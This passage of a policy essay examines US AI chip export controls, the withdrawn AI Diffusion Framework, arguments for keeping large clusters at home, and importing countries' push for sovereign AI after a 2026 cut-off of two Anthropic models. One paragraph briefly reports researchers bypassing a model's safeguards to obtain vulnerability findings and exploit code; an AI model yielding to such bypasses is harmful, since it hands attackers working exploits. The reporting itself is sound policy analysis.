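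The bargaining could even weaken AI law. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list looser regulation of American technology companies among the concessions Washington might seek. A country could then get more chips by repealing some of the rules O'Keefe would want it to adopt.

### How the AI Diffusion Framework worked

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Framework on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes it as the most comprehensive US attempt up to then to use American dominance in AI to regulate access to compute worldwide. The framework required licenses worldwide, with exceptions and limits that varied by country.

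The most favored group consisted of 18 allies and partners. Ten were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The least favored group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally refuse them licenses. All other countries formed a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts it at about 120 countries, but subtracting the other two groups from the UN's 193 members leaves about 150.

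The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, promises "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18 countries. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), is a little stricter. Buyers in those countries had to certify that they wouldn't pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. A German subsidiary of an Indian company didn't qualify for the exemption.

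BIS set most limits for the middle group in total processing performance, the measure it uses to classify chips. Dividing a limit by the H100's score of nearly 16,000 gives the approximate number of H100s it allows.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in the regulation | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
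| Ordinary licenses, with no government agreement | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, with an agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country for 2025–27 | Up to 100,000 |
| "National" validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| "Universal" validated end user | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25 percent outside the favored group | Depends on the company's size |

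The chip numbers match the fact sheet, but the fact sheet leaves out some of the terms. It describes the 1,700-chip exemption as applying to orders, but the regulation set a yearly total for each buyer. It also mentions the 7 percent limit but omits the 25 percent limit. A cloud company that used its full 7 percent in three middle-group countries would have had only 4 percent left for all the others. American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

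Universal status was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favored countries. A company from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time. Chips it bought this way didn't count against the country's allocation, and neither did small orders.

Both kinds of approved company had to meet detailed security requirements. An outside assessor would check each data center every year against a US government security standard. The server area couldn't have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed countries, screen staff for ties to those countries' governments, and store the weights of the most powerful closed models on machines that no other organization used. Twice a year they had to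 send BIS an inventory of their chips. Companies with national status also had to provide a list of customers and a way to show that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

Approved companies needed BIS permission to train the most powerful closed models outside the favored countries, but they could run such models there and make limited adaptations.

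BIS attached nearly all of these requirements to companies. The White House wanted cooperation on export controls, clean energy and technology security from governments that signed agreements. The fact sheet mentions "shared values" in the development and use of AI but no requirement that a government pass an AI law. The regulation came closest to such a requirement by banning approved companies from letting their chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. This rule would have governed the use of AI, but it applied to the operator rather than the country.

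### Poland with and without an agreement

Poland, an EU and NATO member, was in the middle group. Suppose Polish buyers had wanted 120,000 H100s by the end of 2026: 80,000 for a Polish cloud company, 30,000 for ministries and other businesses, and 1,000 for each of ten independent universities.

The universities could have bought their chips without a license. Without an agreement between Warsaw and Washington, the other buyers would have had to share about 50,000 chips, leaving them 60,000 short. The Polish cloud company couldn't have avoided this limit by obtaining national status. Under one passage in the regulation, BIS "may" seek a government agreement before granting that status, but the detailed guidelines require one.

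An American cloud company with universal status could have filled the gap. If it owned the equivalent of one million H100s, it could have placed up to 70,000 of them in Poland. Polish customers would have had enough computing power but would have had to rent half of it from a foreign company. So even a binding limit might have changed who controlled Poland's compute more than how much Poland had.

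An agreement could have doubled Poland's ordinary allocation to about 100,000 H100s. But the cloud company's access to national status would have helped more. Under that status, the company could have owned up to about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026, easily enough to cover its 80,000. The remaining 30,000 would have fit within Poland's original allocation.

In return, Poland would have aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's, and the cloud company would have had to replace any banned Chinese equipment and open its records to BIS. Poland would still have been subject to the European Union's AI Act.

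### Objections and replies

Many governments were offended to be left out of the favored group. India and Israel complained, and Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports objections from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members. An industry source had already warned Winter-Levy that country limits could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have added the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland to the favored group. They would also have told other countries that they could earn a place, which the rule didn't mention.

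A longer list would have satisfied Poland, but not a country that objects to being ranked by Washington. Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, calls it naive to expect middle-group countries to accept permanent dependence, and warns that some might form their own bloc. He also expected the rule to push these countries toward open-weight models, because it restricted exports of closed models' weights but not of published weights. That incentive was probably small for most developers, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. Only developers near the frontier would have needed to publish their weights to avoid the controls.

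Negotiating conditions also takes time. The Biden administration spent months helping broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and Microsoft complained about how long the export licenses took. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China pointed to the delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability. Four US departments can review a license application, and a dispute among them can, in theory, go to the president. Repeating this process for every country could stop exports by accident.

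This is an argument for a general rule like the framework over separate deals. Under the framework, a country that signed nothing could still have received 50,000 H100s through ordinary licenses, far more than most data centers have. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy therefore supported keeping some form of country groups, with more generous terms for partners such as India, which would probably have reached its limit quickly.

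American officials can also misjudge how badly a buyer needs their chips. They may then ask for too little in return for a strategic technology, or ask for so much that the buyer walks away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends relying on more than chip exports by adding limits on training, controls on running powerful models, and identity checks for cloud customers. It recommends that allies adopt these measures together, because customers can exploit gaps between countries' rules.

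Microsoft and Nvidia warned that the framework would push buyers toward China. Both companies had sales at stake, but governments that felt insulted or expected tighter limits later did have a reason to look for another supplier. In late 2024, however, Winter-Levy judged that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many. The warning was therefore more convincing about the following years than about what buyers could do in 2025.

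The framework also had practical weaknesses. A buyer could have set up several shell companies and bought 1,700 exempt chips a year through each. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed cutting the exemption to 300 H100s and then doubling it annually for three years, but that would have raised it to 2,400, above the original 1,700. According to Turkel, critics including the Semiconductor Industry Association considered the rule unenforceable. CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security goals and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling, but urged the government to match any revised rule to what officials could enforce.

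### Withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* gave companies 120 days from publication, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the framework, and a year for some of the security requirements. The Trump administration dropped the framework just before the first deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would issue a formal notice of repeal and, later, a replacement.

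The main conditions therefore never took effect. The regulation included a list for countries that had given Washington the required assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule. The framework shows in detail what conditions on compute could look like, but it is no evidence that governments would have accepted them or that BIS could have enforced them.

Older controls stayed in force. Rules from 2022 still required sellers to get licenses for countries under arms embargoes, and rules from 2023 required them for much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Validated end-user status for data centers also remained, because the framework had only updated an existing program (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

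Washington could therefore still bargain with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and within days signed agreements in the Gulf. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes these agreements as a possible way to build American governance terms into data centers there. Poland no longer faced a limit on its chip purchases and hadn't had to promise anything in return.

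## The case for keeping large computing clusters at home or with close allies

Buyers can ignore the conditions on a sale once the chips have arrived. Some analysts therefore want the largest computing clusters, which link many thousands of chips, to stay in the United States or go only to its closest allies. Winter-Levy calls this a strategy of control. The group he describes would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

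This strategy is meant to keep the most powerful AI in places where the United States and its allies can already regulate it. It would do little to spread AI rules to new countries.

### Jurisdiction

A government has the most authority over machines on its own territory. It can tax them, decide who has access and regulate what users do with them (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). If Congress required an outside safety test before any company trained a model above a certain size, an inspector with a court order could enter a data center in Texas but would need the Emirati government's permission to enter one in Abu Dhabi. Washington could still fine an American operator, but if Emirati law forbade the inspection, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. If an Emirati company ran the cluster, Washington would have even less power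 to enforce the requirement.

The argument applies only to clusters big enough to train frontier models, the most capable ones. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years was a manageable risk. They estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers. For comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by December 2025, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Frontier clusters keep growing, so officials would have to revise any such threshold often.

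The United States has jurisdiction over clusters at home but no federal law of this kind, so for now keeping them there would mostly preserve its ability to regulate later. Chips that stay in the United States need no export license, even if the buyer has a foreign parent company. The Carnegie Endowment explained in May 2026 that BIS therefore has few tools to control who logs in to an American data center from abroad. Congress could close that gap with a new law, but it can't do the same for a data center that Abu Dhabi owns and runs.

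### Theft and seizure

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for building at home. Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might arrive within three or four years and could run on the clusters companies were then planning. He argued that building them in the Middle East would create "an irreversible security risk" because the host government could steal a model's weights or take over the data center. Even an unspoken threat to do so, in his view, would give the host leverage over American policy.

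Model weights are a large file, and anyone who copies it gets the finished model without paying to develop it. A company that runs a model in a foreign data center normally has to put the weights there, so they could be stolen there even if the company trained the model in Texas. People with access to the building can also attempt side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as electromagnetic signals. They can also recruit the staff. Winter-Levy notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, and that such an operation would be easier on Saudi soil.

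Aschenbrenner worries less about where chips are made than about where AGI data centers are located. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data center abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

As precedents for a government seizing a data center, Winter-Levy cites Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal in 1956 and the nationalization of British and American oil interests in Iran and Saudi Arabia. Egypt kept the canal running and collected the tolls, but after Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, a British-led boycott stopped nearly all of its exports. A government that seized a data center would have working machines at first, as Egypt had a working canal. But AI chips last only three to five years, and the government would struggle to get American replacements. That would do little to reassure Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of even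 a few months could be decisive.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* finds that compute also differs from oil because no single place gives a country control over it. Compute depends on chips, software and energy as well as data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that dividing chips among several companies reduces the danger, because a government would find it hard to nationalize the companies' data centers and combine them into one.

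Building at home removes the risk from a foreign host, but it doesn't prevent theft or sabotage. Aschenbrenner's own essay describes security at American AI companies as dreadful, citing a Google employee who copied AI code into a note-taking app and exported it as PDF files. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a data center on American soil could still contain sabotaged parts, because moving the supply chains home would take years.

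War has added a more immediate risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. These were three of the Gulf's 233 data centers, according to MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf*, and Amazon rerouted the work. Insurance was a bigger problem for new projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war coverage rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Winston Ma, writing in Semafor, expects construction to continue because Gulf governments treat data centers as part of a national plan rather than as ordinary property investments. That is plausible, but a government's determination to rebuild doesn't make its territory safer for American models.

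### More competitors and less time for testing

Any company that delays a model for safety tests risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. Winter-Levy reports the concern that this pressure, already strong between the United States and China, would get worse if exported chips allowed three or four countries to compete at the frontier. More governments would also have to sign any agreement to slow down, and each would have more rivals to monitor.

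Chips alone don't make a country a serious competitor. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many would-be buyers lack the necessary researchers, although Gulf states do have the money and energy. Who controls the chips matters more than where they are. A Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi that serves Emirati hospitals doesn't create a new competitor, but selling the same chips to an Emirati AI company might. Restricting exports also does nothing about competition among American companies, which can push one another to skip tests too.

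Supporters of restriction accept that the American lead won't last forever, but they think even a temporary lead is valuable. Aschenbrenner describes it as the margin that would let developers get safety right. He argues that if a thief took the weights of a model that could automate AI research, that margin would disappear and both sides would have to rush. But a lead improves safety only if someone uses it for testing. If American companies spend an extra six months building a stronger model instead, they may reach the dangerous stage sooner with no better safeguards.

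### Two assumptions

The case is much stronger if very powerful AI is near. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a lead of a few months is worth little. Evidence from late 2026 favors the shorter timeline. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. But when Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Forecasts this uncertain can still justify caution about exports that would be hard to undo, such as a million chips for one foreign company, but they give much less reason for caution about a cluster of 10,000.

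Restricting exports also works only if no other supplier can fill the gap. If Saudi Arabia could buy an equally good cluster from China, Washington would lose its influence by refusing to sell, and the cluster would still be built. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, repeated Winter-Levy's earlier judgment that China couldn't yet make such an offer. This may change, but what Chinese factories can supply in the 2030s will matter less if powerful AI arrives sooner.

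### Power, allies and influence

In that article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called worries about finding enough electricity in the United States "overblown". A year later, in their paper with Tawil, they wrote that the physical constraints were "too binding" for the country to build the world's AI infrastructure alone. From 2000 to 2023, the United States added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of constant generating capacity, while AI data centers worldwide will probably need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030.

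Aschenbrenner's answer was natural gas. He estimated that companies could build 100 gigawatts of gas plants in roughly two years for about $100 billion. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has already sold out through 2028. Public opposition is growing too. Keegan reports in *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill* that lawmakers in at least 11 states have proposed pausing data center construction.

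Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center and found that each year spent waiting for power costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the center's lifetime value. A rule that made a company wait a year for an American site when it could have built abroad would therefore cost the company roughly that much per 100 megawatts. But before accounting for the war, the typical large project took almost as long in the United Arab Emirates (22 months) as in the United States (24 months). The Gulf countries also generated less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States in 2023, so they couldn't replace it as a site for most of the world's AI.

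Close allies offer more room for large clusters, and in 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, which have abundant energy. Building there would also address the complaint that restricting exports leaves allies out of the economic gains. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Allies that get nothing from an American-led group have reason to look for other partners. France and the United Arab Emirates are already planning a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion.

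Including allies weakens the jurisdiction argument. A cluster in Finland is under Finnish and EU law, and an American regulator would need Finland's cooperation to inspect it, so the case for building there depends on trusting the Finnish government. Someone who mainly wants strong AI rules might prefer Finland, because the EU already has an AI law.

Countries outside the club are a harder problem. India and the United Arab Emirates have tentatively joined international work on AI safety, but Winter-Levy notes that this cooperation could quickly end if Washington cut off their access to compute. The Middle East Institute warns that turning away willing Gulf partners would leave an opening for China. Washington would also lose most of its influence over rules in these countries, since it can't attach conditions to chips it refuses to sell. It would keep some influence if their companies could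 still rent computing time from American data centers.

### Company-run data centers abroad

A compromise is to let American companies own and run clusters in countries that are not close allies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend considering joint ventures or American subsidiaries for the biggest shipments, because the US government can hold an American company responsible. The host country may have less control in practice than its rights over its territory suggest. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites a study of 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies kept control of the computing.

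This arrangement largely addresses the concern about new competitors, as long as the operator doesn't rent most of the cluster to one foreign developer. It helps less with theft and hardly at all with seizure, because the host country can still reach the building and its staff. It could also draw the industry overseas. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy fear that once one American developer takes cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors will feel they have to follow. They would allow some American-run data centers in the Gulf, but not the companies' largest operations, and would sell Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

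### Support in Washington

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI's safety, economic effects and environmental harm. It would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

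Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build computing clusters faster at home, while the bill would halt their construction there. Its export ban would apply even to a close ally that had no such laws, and a country outside the club could escape the ban by passing them. The bill ties chip sales to foreign AI law more directly than the AI Diffusion Framework did, and is closer to O'Keefe's proposal for a club with shared rules.

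Other chip-export measures have better prospects, but they mainly target China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach three of these measures to the annual defense bill.

The executive branch has gone further on third countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring new licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on. His reason was diversion, not keeping clusters at home, but a license requirement also lets officials refuse a large cluster for other reasons.

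Researchers have moved toward arguing for a larger group of countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still want most of the world's AI compute in democracies and warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf, but they would work with Gulf states and say democracies don't need a monopoly. Their proposed coalition could include India, one of the countries that Winter-Levy's 2024 account of the control strategy left out. With India, the coalition would generate well over as much electricity as China.

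## How importing countries see it

Governments that import AI compute worry most about losing access to it. They ask who could cut off the supply, how quickly, and what they could still run afterward. Their answer is usually called "sovereign AI", meaning control over the AI infrastructure, data or models a country depends on. Governments vary widely in how much control they want.

The European Union presents its dependence on foreign technology as a risk to public services. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in June 2026 that Europe could not risk depending on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running".

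India's government puts more weight on access. At the G7 summit that month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). India also supports its own models, such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for use in health care and education. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as aiming for models that are useful in India rather than ones that match the world's best.

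*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore built its national model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and that the city government of Rio de Janeiro also built a model on Qwen. Kenya uses its geothermal energy to attract foreign partners for a data center campus. All three governments still use foreign technology, but they differ over which parts they want to control themselves.

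### What a country can control

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, asking what a state controls at each layer of the technology and what that control costs. The table gives their rough estimates for a country starting with little or no AI capability, and what it would still need from abroad.

| Layer | What national control involves | Rough cost | What the country would still need |
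|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Training models as good as the best | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips and expert staff |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The original model and chips |
| Running models | Data centers under domestic control | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, spare parts and software updates |
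| Data | Laws on who may hold data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Cooperation from foreign operators |
| Testing and staff | Experts who can evaluate, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models they test |

The chips themselves are out of reach for nearly everyone. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chip-making machines.

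Most countries can't afford to train frontier models. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI program, draws about 5 megawatts.

Better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years it takes roughly an eighth as much. A country that can't match this year's best model may therefore be able to build something like an earlier one, which is good enough for many public services. An older model is less reassuring in cybersecurity, where attackers may have the newer one.

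### Buying from both sides

A government or company can use both American and Chinese products so that neither supplier can shut it down. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They point out that the US president told national security agencies to do much the same in a June 2026 memorandum.

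This works better for models than for chips, because a ministry can't quickly replace a building full of Nvidia chips. Chinese models also carry a risk, because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future versions, though it couldn't take back copies that users had already downloaded.

A downloaded model is useful only to someone with the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its Kimi K3 model. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, one installation would cost a few million dollars, which most governments could afford. Serving a whole country's hospitals and schools would take many more chips.

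### Hosting foreign data centers

Hosting gives a government legal authority over the building, the staff and the data inside. Kenya takes this approach with its campus, and so do some richer countries. In May 2026 the French company Thales agreed with Google Cloud to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Telefónica signed a similar agreement for Spain.

But the host still depends on the exporter for replacement chips, which may need another export license, and for software updates and security fixes. Without them, the data center gradually falls behind its competitors and becomes easier to attack.

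Importing countries also depend on the companies that supply the models running in their data centers. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too. A data center in Frankfurt with German owners and staff would also have had to stop offering them. German law could have protected its customers' data, but not their access to the models, because Anthropic would still have had to follow American law.

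### Building at home

The EU has the most ambitious plan outside the United States and China. Its proposed tech sovereignty package covers chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). One of the proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

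The package aims to secure €422 billion in investment. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) divides this into €200 billion for data centers, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and gigafactories (large AI computing sites), and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of this is money the Commission hopes to attract, and Nolan reports that it hasn't confirmed how to finance the targets.

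Even if the money arrives, Europe will stay far behind. Under an existing program, the EU plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 processors each. Five of them together would have fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. Europe would also still import the chips.

The proposed purchasing rules are fairly weak too. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an initiative to promote European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

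Two cheaper options are to build less computing capacity or to share it with other countries. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, thinks Europe should concentrate on smaller models that need less computing power. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Pooling spreads the cost, but it makes each member depend on its partners, and all of them may still depend on Nvidia.

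### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from using the two models, whether inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

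Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its claim was right, the order denied American allies a capability they could get from a Chinese company.

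Before the order, Woodward and Rogoyski note, the United States had never enforced export controls against access to a running AI model, and foreigners' remote use of American software hadn't generally counted as an export. Governments that rented AI from American companies could no longer assume that export controls applied only to hardware.

Foreign politicians reacted within a day. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to Euronews (2026). Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back. On Sunday the European Commission said it was assessing the effect on users and warned that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on Monday that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official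 says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She urged the EU to adopt its sovereignty measures quickly.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026), published the same day, said a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The council called for enough computing power to develop European models, and wanted to keep American companies from taking all of it.

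At the G7 summit in France, the United Kingdom asked for an exemption and Washington refused. President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans wouldn't buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the restrictions deprived cyber defenders of their best tools.

Competitors saw an opportunity. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promoted it as something any company could download and run. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, encouraged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

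On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. As of June 30, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could use Mythos 5. DW reported that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

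### Did buyers lose trust?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged trust in American AI and that this trust will be hard to rebuild. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give Washington more leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on the United States. If they are right, using control over AI this way could undermine the spread of American standards.

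Officials' statements support this view, but government purchases are weaker evidence for it. The EU announced its €422 billion package nine days before the cut-off. Some European governments had already moved public offices off Microsoft products, and American tariffs and demands for Greenland, unrelated to AI, had damaged trust. The CNAS index shows a growing share of state-backed projects with no disclosed foreign partner, but its data end in June, too early to reflect many decisions made after the cut-off.

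Graylin and Rosenwasser say it was no coincidence that Z.ai, Rio de Janeiro and Sakana presented their models when they did. They may be right about the timing and the advertising, but Z.ai and Rio released their models within two days of the order, so they must have decided much earlier to build them. The Next Web writes that the shutdown turned Mistral's promise of models nobody can switch off into a "procurement argument". That probably helps Mistral's sales staff, but we can't tell from it how many customers have switched.

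The opposing argument is that buyers with no equally good alternative will complain and keep buying. For example, on the day Macron threatened not to buy American models, he discussed with technology executives how Europeans could get them through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption before it sought a substitute. The EU also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, in June.

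Companies seem even less willing to give up performance. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Raconteur that most European businesses choose AI suppliers mainly for performance and value. He sees more concern in regulated industries and among companies with valuable trade secrets. SAP, Germany's largest software company, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

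Buyers can also keep buying while they prepare to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe was distrustful enough to build its own expensive system, Galileo, but it didn't boycott GPS. Galileo didn't begin offering services until 2016, and many phones now use both.

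Something similar in AI would still weaken the case for spreading standards through dependence. A hospital that wants to be able to switch from Claude to Qwen within a day has to design its software to work with both. Lock-in depends on features and conventions that only one supplier offers, and the hospital will avoid them. The effect should be strongest for models, because the June order didn't affect foreign buyers' chips and many of the alternative models run on American hardware.

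Some of this will depend on how often Washington causes such interruptions. A single 19-day interruption probably won't make most companies rebuild their systems, but several might, especially if open-weight models keep improving. In tests by the British and American governments in July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. That gap is still large, but no open-weight model had completed the attack before.

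### The American AI Exports Program from Europe

European governments now have to judge American offers with this episode in mind. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, gives two readings of the American AI Exports Program. In the first, the Trump administration felt pressure to respond to popular Chinese models and created the program without a clear plan, and departments still disagree about how to deal with foreign partners.

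In the second reading, the program is an aggressive tool of trade policy. Washington could offer the chips or models it restricts only to countries that also buy the rest of the American package. It could also offer concessions on unrelated matters in exchange for AI purchases. The call for proposals contains no such demand, which fits the first reading better, but a later administration could add one without redesigning the program. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture of the two readings.

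GPPi advises Europeans not to assume that the program is mainly about them. It expects much of the effort to go to large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. European companies could benefit by joining the American consortia. Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens, SAP and Schneider Electric showed some interest when the Commerce Department asked for comments.

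This creates an awkward choice for Europe. If it supports its own suppliers, it will pay more and, for now, get weaker products. If it buys the American package, it gets better technology sooner but gives Washington more to threaten it with. GPPi wants European governments to decide separately for each layer of the AI stack, which seems sensible because Europe has much more to offer in network equipment and industrial software than in chips or frontier models.

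### Proposals to reassure buyers

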